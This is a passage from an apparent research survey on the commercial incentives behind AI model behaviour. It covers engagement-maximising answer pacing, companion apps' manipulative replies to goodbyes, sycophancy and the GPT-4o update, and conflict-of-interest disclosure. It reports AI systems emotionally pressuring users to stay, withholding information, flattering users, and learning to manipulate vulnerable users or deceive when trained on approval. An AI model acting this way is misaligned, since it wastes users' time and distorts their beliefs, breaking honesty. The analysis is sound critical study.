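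If the assistant saved everything for the last minute, the deployer would be tempted to postpone it again, because a user who has waited almost five minutes would wait up to five more for the whole answer. A user who expected this wouldn't start. Equal instalments remove the temptation. After three minutes, for example, the user would wait up to two more for the remaining facts, which is how long the assistant already plans to take. In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) prove more generally that a platform can always arrange its information so that it will later want to keep to its plan, because it can't take back what the user has already learned.

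The user does better if a rival assistant is available. If the rival would give the whole answer in two minutes, the slower assistant can't hold an informed user for longer than that, and the user keeps at least 3.

### Rare but decisive answers

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) studies a user who wants information to make a decision and can stop at any time. The user can absorb information only at a limited rate and, all else equal, prefers to spend less time. A platform controls everything the user learns and profits from the user's attention.

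The platform's best plan is to send rare but conclusive signals, which Hébert and Zhong call "dilution". The five-minute example gives a simple version, if we ignore the limit on how fast the user can absorb information. Each minute, the user has a one-in-five chance of getting the full answer and otherwise learns nothing. Another minute costs 1 and brings an average benefit of 5 × 1/5 = 1, so the user is just willing to stay. This remains true however long they have waited, because the chance never changes.

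The average wait is five minutes, but about a third of users wait longer than that (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and about a tenth wait more than ten. Users who wait that long lose more time than the answer is worth. They stay because they can't recover the minutes they have already waited, and waiting one more minute is still worthwhile.

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this kind of plan to adverts that users can't skip. When one ends, the viewer gets either the content or another advert. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a platform does best with a fixed wait if each extra minute earns it less than the one before, and with a random wait if each earns it more. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024) finds that the relative patience of the two sides also affects whether information comes abruptly or gradually.

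In Hébert and Zhong's main model, the user ends up no better off than if the platform had given them no information. If the user stood to gain anything, the platform could use that gain to keep them longer. The platform doesn't need to commit to its plan in advance, provided that users stay as uncertain as they were at the start until the decisive signal arrives. Users who became more certain would leave, while those who became less certain would value the answer more, and the platform would be tempted to make them wait longer. A platform that sells attention never wants to settle the question early, whatever the answer is, unlike a seller with a good product, who wants to prove that it is good.

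How a platform earns money also affects what users learn. If it earns money from all the attention users give its information, it provides information that is "narrow but deep". Users learn more about the question than they would have chosen to, and end up with more extreme beliefs. If the platform earns money only when users engage with irrelevant material, such as adverts they click, it mixes that material with just enough useful information to keep them there.

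These results assume that the platform knows exactly what the user wants and controls all their information. Few assistants have that much control, so real users probably keep some of the benefit. Users can also enjoy slow answers. *Suspense and surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) models people who enjoy finding out gradually, as readers of mystery novels do. Someone who talks to a chatbot for company may also want the conversation to last.

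### When the sender also wants a particular decision

In other models of information released over time, the sender cares what the receiver does. In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studies a sender who watches a changing situation and can commit in advance to a rule for reporting it. Cheng and You describe a version in which the receiver doesn't look ahead and changes course once a change seems likely enough. Suppose someone will stay in a chat until they think their concert tickets have probably gone on sale. To keep them there longer, an assistant would say nothing about the sale until they were about to leave, then release information partly at random.

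Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2020), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, consider a salesperson who can't commit to what they will say next. Each moment of the pitch takes effort from both sides, and the buyer can walk away or buy at any time. If the buyer expects to learn little, they decide immediately. The salesperson then has to try for a quick sale while giving very little information, which confirms the buyer's low expectations.

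The conversation can also benefit the buyer. A buyer who expects more information will wait instead of buying if the pitch contains little, so the seller has to provide more. When talking takes very little effort, Che and colleagues find that almost any result between the seller's ideal and full honesty is possible. In the running example, outcomes range from 60% of users buying and gaining nothing on average to 30% buying and gaining 0.3. Unlike Hébert and Zhong's platform, this seller doesn't want to prolong the conversation for its own sake.

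A sender can also keep someone working by delaying bad news. In Ely and Szydlowski (2020), *Moving the Goalposts*, a worker learns that a task is difficult only after doing enough of it to make finishing worthwhile. Suppose getting an assistant to fix a spreadsheet is worth five minutes of the user's time, and takes three minutes in 60% of cases and eight in the rest. A user who knew it would take eight minutes wouldn't start, but one who finds out after three minutes has only five left and may as well finish. Warning users at the start would give them an average gain of 1.2 minutes (0.6 × 2), while warning them after three minutes reduces that gain to zero and raises the average time spent from 1.8 minutes to 5.

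A deployer may want both attention and a sale. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that in a simple case with two possible states and two possible decisions, the deployer should either focus on attention or hold the user until a fixed time and then persuade them in a single step. If it chooses the second strategy, it has to leave the user enough benefit to make the wait worthwhile.

### Delays, partial answers and invitations to continue

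An assistant that followed these models would delay the most useful fact, answer in parts, end each part with a reason to continue, and discourage the user from leaving.

Delays and partial answers are hard to identify from a single conversation, because the assistant may not have known the missing fact. Cheng and You propose measuring how much each message adds to what earlier messages revealed about the truth. They treat a low value as a sign of deliberate withholding, but it could also mean that the assistant had nothing left to say. A better test might be to ask the same question again, request a complete answer in one reply, and see which facts appear earlier.

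An offer such as "Would you like me to compare the batteries?" is just as ambiguous. It saves the user some typing if the battery is a new topic, but if the user had asked which laptop would last through a long flight, the first answer should have included the comparison. So counting such offers would not be enough to show that an assistant is stretching out its answers.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

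Apps that offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners provide more direct evidence of resistance to users leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot and about 12% of those with the wellbeing app Flourish. The rate was over half in some of the longest conversations. A goodbye gives the app a chance to respond before the user leaves.

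They then tested six popular companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, followed by a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Showed adverts | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
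| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

On average, 37.4% of replies were manipulative across the five apps other than Flourish, or about 31% across all six. The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", but no human users took part in this test. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user with questions, or hinted at something worth staying for.

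Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time, so its result fits the idea that revenue encourages these replies. But it is only one app, and Chai, which showed adverts, had less than half the rate of Replika, which showed none. Some of the clinginess may come from the fictional characters that the chatbots play. The test measured only the apps' replies, so it cannot show whether their makers intended them.

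To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six randomly chosen replies and could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply's wording differed slightly between the two studies.

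| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
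| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, must refer to messages, because the time people stayed rose at most about sixfold, by 82 seconds.

The most effective reply promised information and held it back, which is broadly consistent with the pacing models. It worked by making people curious. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity ratings from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57. It worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

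The other replies seem to have kept people talking partly by annoying them. Anger was associated with more messages and words, but not with more time, which suggests that people protested in short bursts. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, even when the chatbot had described grabbing them by the arm.

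Begging and grabbing greatly increased people's wish to quit, but hinting at "one more thing" did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Deployers concerned about their reputation may therefore avoid the crudest tactics but keep the most effective one.

Begging is probably bad business. It kept people for an extra 26 seconds, or about 3% of a 15-minute session. If revenue depends on total time, the deployer loses money once begging reduces future sessions by more than about 3%. The hint added about 9%, so it could drive away more users and still increase revenue. These rough figures assume that the effect lasts, but users who heard about "one more thing" every evening would presumably stop asking about it.

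The participants were paid strangers in a single session, and the second group only imagined using the app. People long attached to a companion might find it harder to leave, or might know its habits well enough to ignore them. De Freitas and colleagues also deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, so the results don't give a rate for them.

### When long conversations lose money

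The deployer pays for the computing power behind each extra reply, so it may prefer short conversations. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, every answer has this cost, so an advert-free answer to a non-paying user loses money immediately. From a subscriber, the deployer earns the subscription price minus the cost of computing.

Suppose each reply costs the deployer 1 cent. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and gets 500 replies leaves the deployer with $15. If the assistant spread every answer over five replies, the same questions would take 2,500 replies and the deployer would lose $5, so the quick answer is better for both the user and the deployer.

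Adverts change this only if there are enough of them. If an advert earns 3 cents on average, the deployer needs to show one with at least a third of its replies to cover the cost. With an advert after every fourth reply, a longer conversation loses money. The deployer would have more reason to prolong conversations if computing became cheaper or advertisers paid more.

Message limits can also make partial answers profitable. If a free plan allows ten messages a day and partial answers stretch each question from one message to five, the user runs out after two questions and has more reason to upgrade. Companion apps also pay for computing, but that cost evidently hasn't been enough to eliminate messages that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

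A deployer that relies on subscriptions gains more when users renew next month than when they stay another five minutes tonight. Both quick, useful answers and flattery can bring users back.

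## Agreeing with the user: is sycophancy commercial?

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts warrant. It is commercial if it exists or persists because it raises the deployer's revenue or engagement. Showing this would require evidence that models flatter users, that users reward them for it, and that deployers keep the flattery for that reason. There is good evidence that models flatter users and mixed evidence that users reward it, but very little evidence about why deployers keep it.

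### What counts as sycophancy

An assistant that calls a weak business plan brilliant is clearly sycophantic, but one that lists the plan's strengths and never mentions its weaknesses is harder to classify. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they covered by what the assistant favours and how openly it does so. The table gives the number of papers on each kind of behaviour, with some papers counted more than once.

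| What the assistant favours | Openly | Through tone, framing or omission |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that can be checked | 44 | 11 |
| An opinion or preference | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

Researchers have mostly studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. They have done less research on models that leave out evidence against the user's opinion, which is the form of sycophancy closest to a sales assistant's omissions.

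Different measures can give opposite results. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark, SycEval, and the least on another, ELEPHANT. SycEval tests whether a model changes its answer when a user disputes a fact, and ELEPHANT tests how it responds to requests for personal advice. A model may well back down easily on facts and still be blunt about a user's quarrel with a friend.

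Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed widely about which of 24 behaviours count as sycophantic. On a scale from −3 to 3, unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while indirect ways of pleasing a person, such as mirroring their style, averaged only 0.14. A claim that sycophancy is growing or profitable therefore means little unless we know which kind it refers to.

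### Why an adviser would agree

Economists explained agreeable advisers long before chatbots existed. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Canice Prendergast (1993) considered a manager who pays a worker to research a question but can't see how good the research is. The manager compares the worker's report with their own impression and pays more when the two match. A worker who can guess the manager's opinion then has reason to report it instead of their own findings. A larger bonus makes the worker try harder but also conform more, so a firm that wants honest reports may do better with a small bonus or none.

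Like the manager, the people who score a model's answers during training can only compare an answer with their own opinion when they can't check it. Training for high scores will probably teach the model some real skill and some tendency to agree, even if nobody involved is thinking about revenue.

Agreement can also look like accuracy to a user who has no wish to be flattered. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, used this idea to explain why news outlets slant their reports towards what their customers already believe. Suppose a user is 80% sure that their business plan is sound. They think the assistant is equally likely to be an expert, which always reports the truth, or ignorant, in which case it guesses at random. From the user's point of view, an expert would call the plan sound with probability 0.8 and an ignorant assistant with probability 0.5.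 Bayes' rule then gives

P(expert | says "sound") = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

P(expert | says "flawed") = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

An expert assistant that knows the plan is flawed would therefore look twice as likely to be an expert if it called the plan sound. This happens even though the user reasons correctly, because they can judge the assistant only by their own belief.

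This changes if the user later learns the truth. Wrongly answering "sound" would then prove the assistant ignorant, while correctly answering "flawed" would raise the probability that it is an expert to 0.67. If the assistant cares only about its reputation and the user expects honest reports, honesty serves it better once the chance that the user learns the truth exceeds about one in three. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise found that slant shrinks when customers get independent evidence, and that competition can reduce it. Their model predicts the most agreement where users never learn the truth, as with credence goods.

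Egorov and Sonin (2026) model a different motive in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. Their AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to be true. Sophisticated users allow for the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information.

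These two theories predict different things for someone who hopes their plan is sound but expects that it isn't. An assistant protecting its reputation for accuracy would tell them the plan is flawed, while one meant to make them feel good would encourage them. Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when hopes and expectations differ like this. They show that a researcher could vary hopes and expectations separately to work out how far an AI's advice responds to the facts.

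An assistant can mislead a careful reasoner even if it says only true things. Suppose a user gives their plan a 50% chance of being sound, and each relevant fact has a two in three chance of being favourable if the plan is sound and a one in three chance if it isn't. If three facts picked at random were all favourable, the probability would rise to 8/9. But an assistant choosing from a long list can find three favourable facts about almost any plan, so hearing them should leave the user at about 50%. A user who assumes the facts were picked at random will arrive at 8/9 instead, even if they make no other mistake.

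*A rational analysis of the effects of sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that people who keep getting evidence chosen to fit their current theory grow more confident without getting closer to the truth. *Sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiraling, even in ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates long conversations with a chatbot. Some simulated users became confident of false beliefs even when the chatbot never stated a falsehood, and even when users knew it might be sycophantic. Knowing how an assistant selects what it says helps users much more than knowing only that it may be selective.

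### How often models agree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A language model classified the models' replies. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions in response to 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the statements about harmful acts.

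The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to be a difference in percentage points. In the advice requests, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper reports the models' rate as 48% above that. If these are percentage points, the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time, more than twice the human rate. The calculation includes only replies that clearly took a side, which the median model gave to 885 of the 3,027 advice requests.

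Rates can be much lower under other definitions. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's own data on its Claude models, which show sycophancy in 9% of conversations where the user doesn't push back and 18% of those where the user does.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 54 models from eight companies by sending each one 60 opening messages, each describing a decision and the user's leaning. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. This tendency was somewhat weaker in the earliest models, and its rise since 2024 has been small and statistically insignificant. This suggests that models are not becoming steadily more sycophantic, at least in this respect, but there is no sign of improvement either. OpenAI said that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, yet Ye and colleagues report that the model still does poorly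 on ELEPHANT's personal-advice questions.

### Agreeable advice can still improve decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment is the best evidence that sycophancy may do less harm than people fear. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or what a taxpayer owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first chatted for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version of the chatbot had an ordinary system prompt, and the other had an added instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

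If flattery pushes people further toward what they already favour, chatting should widen the gap between the average choices of people who lean opposite ways. The table gives this gap in standard deviations, which measure how much choices vary.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's reasons that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
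| Gap between people leaning opposite ways | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The estimates showed a narrowing for 25 of the 30 decisions, though the effect was statistically significant for only ten. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. On questions with a correct answer, participants also made smaller errors after chatting.

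The most likely explanation is that people got useful information along with the flattery. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked some reasons on the other side, so even a minority of opposing reasons can change their mind. But the more sycophantic chatbot had almost no moderating effect, and across all the decisions, each extra percentage point of supporting reasons was associated with a gap about 0.011 wider. On that basis, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of reasons for both sides would have narrowed the gap by roughly another 0.13. This suggests that sycophantic advice can be better than none but worse than balanced advice, though the estimate is only a projection from a correlation.

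Personal conflicts may be different. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their past with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those it endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Every participant talked to an AI, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been better off with no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment can show that, but it covered few decisions that touched on people's sense of who they are, and they acknowledge that sycophancy may do more damage in those decisions.

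### What users reward

In the same experiment on past quarrels, people the AI endorsed said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. Participants often called a sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest", which would make sense if they took agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy drives engagement, but they measured what people said they would do, and participants had no chance to return to the AI. They also compared the sycophantic AI with one that disapproved, leaving out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The 13% difference may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery.

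Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra flattery. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although this difference was only marginally significant. The question had a small real stake, since the answer determined a later chat for 1% of participants. However, the experiment didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than usual, so it didn't test whether a deployer would lose users by reducing flattery.

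Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three versions whose system prompts asked it to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. About 200 people then discussed political questions with one of the four versions, and about 200 others got feedback on emails they had written.

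People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default. With only about 50 people per version, each study could easily have missed small differences, but the overall pattern agrees with the other results. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) also found that people's trust in an AI rose and then fell as it validated them more.

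Users seem to reward a moderate amount of agreement, close to what models already provide. A deployer has little to gain from more flattery but might lose some goodwill by sharply reducing agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have matched their models to users' tastes. That is plausible, but training on people's ratings would produce the same result even if no company had looked at its revenue.

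Users may enjoy one part of sycophancy and be misled by another. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) that separated validating language from one-sided facts. Validation mainly made the chatbot more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of reasons predicted the effect on people's choices better than flattery did. If this holds generally, a deployer could keep the friendly tone, include the unwelcome facts and lose few users.

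A trial registered in May 2026, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), should help explain why people reward agreement. The researchers planned to have 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's answers, which vary separately in correctness and in agreement with the participant. Some participants learn the right answer before rating and others only afterwards. Those who don't yet know it may prefer agreement because they think they are right, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. If people who already know the right answer still prefer a wrong one that agrees with them, they must like agreement for its own sake. In the registration, the researchers mention large differences in a pilot but not their direction, and they don't seem to have published results yet.

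### Training on approval

If users reward agreement, a model trained on their reactions should learn to agree. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated an extreme version of this effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

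El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*, the study in which a model trained to win audiences invented a claim about a product's material, reports a similar trade-off. In its sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. Language models simulated the audiences, and the researchers measured misrepresentation, not flattery. Both studies show that training for approval can make a model less honest, but neither shows that a company has trained a commercial assistant this way for profit.

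### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. By April 28 it was withdrawing the update, after users complained of absurd praise. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

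OpenAI published its own account of the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The small share of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the favourable user data.

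Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that how often people came back had become an important measure of success inside OpenAI. The company tested several versions of the update on trial users. According to four employees, users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures.

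This episode is the strongest evidence of a commercial pull towards sycophancy. Real users returned more often to a sycophantic model, and their response helped OpenAI decide to launch it. But that version may also have differed from the others in other ways, so nobody can say how much of the extra use came from flattery. OpenAI also didn't knowingly keep a sycophantic model for profit. It had not measured the sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days of the complaints. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A trial lasting a few days may well favour a model that people would tire of in a month.

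OpenAI's next steps are harder to interpret. It went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so some sycophancy persisted for reasons other than its appeal to users. In August, OpenAI replaced that version with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality.

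A company that cared only about usage would probably not have released GPT-5 in that form. But the October memo shows that managers saw a link between the model's manner and its popularity, and that they were under pressure to act on that link. The reporting contains no evidence that they asked for more flattery in the memo. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them, and this is true for many users.

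### What would show a commercial motive

A deployer could measure the value of sycophancy by randomly assigning users to versions of a model that differ only in how much they agree with and praise the user. One version would need to be less sycophantic than the current model, and the test would need to run for months and record renewals, advertising income and return visits. Academic researchers can rarely do this. If 60% of users normally return after a month, reliably detecting a rise to 61% takes about 38,000 users in each group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI could run such a test on a tiny fraction of them.

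Even a clear result would show only that sycophancy is profitable. To show that a deployer keeps it for that reason, one would need records of the deployer's launch decisions, including how sycophantic each candidate model was, how often users returned to it, and why managers chose one over the others. The strongest evidence of a commercial motive would be that a company rejected an equally capable but less sycophantic model because fewer users returned to it. If a company repeatedly accepted lower usage in exchange for more honest answers, that would be good evidence against a commercial motive.

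Outsiders could also compare sycophancy across deployers with different sources of income, or between the consumer and business versions of the same model. If revenue from users' time or goodwill drives sycophancy, models should be more sycophantic where that revenue matters more. There is already some evidence that revenue isn't the whole explanation. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested have open weights, and their developers earn nothing from longer conversations when someone else runs the model. Sycophancy was still widespread in these tests, which suggests that ordinary training on people's preferences is enough to produce it. Revenue may have more effect on how hard a company tries to remove it.

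## Telling users about the deployer's interest: labels and the law

Users can rarely see how a deployer profits from an answer, so an obvious remedy is to require the deployer to tell them. A label such as "Sponsored" is easy to add and discloses that interest without restricting choice. How much it helps depends on what users already believe and how the deployer responds.

### What a label should change in theory

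Suppose half the users in the running example are credulous and the assistant tells everybody to buy. The deployer then has to disclose in a label that it earns a commission on every sale.

| | Gain per credulous user | Gain per skeptical user | Deployer's gain per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Label convinces half of the credulous users | −0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Label convinces all of them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
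| Honest advice that everybody believes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Skeptical users learn nothing from the label because they already assumed that the assistant had something to sell. Credulous users who take the label seriously stop buying and save 0.4 each. Even a perfect label only protects people from bad advice, but it might indirectly lead to good advice. Once the label has convinced more than two-fifths of the credulous users, fewer than 30% of all users are still credulous. The deployer would then earn more from an honest assistant, if it could convince users that the assistant was honest.

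A label can save credulous users more than this if the seller is free to raise the price. In the example, the product costs 1 and is worth 2 to a user it suits and nothing to anyone else. A credulous user who is told it suits them would pay up to 2, and at that price would lose 1.4 on average. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, show that sellers exploit naive customers this way, charging them more and paying advisers higher commissions to steer the advice. Competition doesn't stop this, because an adviser who charged an open fee for honest advice would look like a bad deal to people who think they already get it free.

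Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of 6,000 Europeans who had recently bought investment products, in which more than half believed that advisers or sellers' staff gave completely independent advice. In the model in their earlier paper, *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2010), a general warning is enough if it makes such customers wary, but that effect may also make firms reluctant to give one.

Skeptical users can also benefit if the label shows the size of the commission. When commissions are secret, a seller who raises one gets more recommendations and can still charge the same price, because customers don't know that the advice has become less reliable. If customers can see the commission, they will pay less for a product that earns the adviser more, so the seller has a reason to keep the commission low. The word "Sponsored" doesn't have this effect, because it looks the same whether the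 deployer earns 1% or 20%.

### When disclosure makes advice less informative

Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that an adviser and the person advised can both do better when the adviser's bias stays hidden. In the laptop example from the cheap-talk model, suppose an upselling shop wants every customer to buy a laptop 0.3 more powerful than they need, while a clearance shop wants them to buy one 0.3 less powerful. If customers know which shop they are in, the bias is too large for any honest communication, and everybody buys 0.5.

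If customers think the two kinds of shop are equally likely, the assistant can still send two informative messages, "powerful" and "modest". The upselling shop's assistant recommends a powerful machine to anyone who needs more than 0.2, and the clearance shop's assistant does so only for those who need more than 0.8. Customers buy 0.66 when they hear "powerful" and 0.34 when they hear "modest". Their average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.058, and both shops also do better.

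This is a weak argument against labelling commissions. The example works only if customers can't guess which way the adviser is biased, whereas a deployer with a sponsored product is biased towards that product.

Disclosure can also make users read too much into silence. In the battery example, suppose the assistant knows the battery life only half the time and wants it to seem as long as possible. A user who knows this will estimate about 7.1 hours when the assistant is silent, because it may be hiding a 4-hour or 6-hour battery. But if the assistant doesn't know the battery life, the best guess is 8 hours. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) finds that disclosure can hurt the person advised when the adviser's bias is small, partly because of this excess suspicion.

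Competition between sponsors also complicates disclosure. *Transparency and competition for influence* (Amaral-Garcia, Calzolari and colleagues, 2026) studies payments from parties with opposing interests to people such as doctors and financial advisers. When the payments are public, each payer builds its own sphere of influence, so rival payments no longer offset each other and choices become more polarised.

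### How human advisers behave after disclosing

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). In its experiment, 147 students estimated the value of coins in six jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Each student received a suggestion from an adviser, who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

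Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. For some of the advisers with this conflict, a bold note under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these averages:

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
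| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators allowed for some of it, but not enough, and their guesses became less accurate. Their earnings also fell, though the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The task was flawed because people tend to underestimate the value of jars of coins, which here averaged $18.16, so discounting an inflated suggestion could take an estimator further from the truth.

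A second experiment, with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh, largely avoided this problem. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand $255,000. Estimators now discounted the disclosed advice significantly, but they still earned less than when the conflict was hidden (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

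*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect clients to apply, or they may feel entitled to mislead someone who has been warned. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the evidence that advisers deliberately offset the discount was mixed, because a smaller group became more restrained after disclosure. The evidence for entitlement was stronger. People judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

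Disclosure can also pressure the person being advised. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much on average as the other. Advisers with a conflict of interest gained only if the person chose the worse roll. Among people advised to choose it, 52% did so when the conflict was hidden and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. People told of the conflict trusted the advice less but found it harder to refuse, because refusing now implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict.

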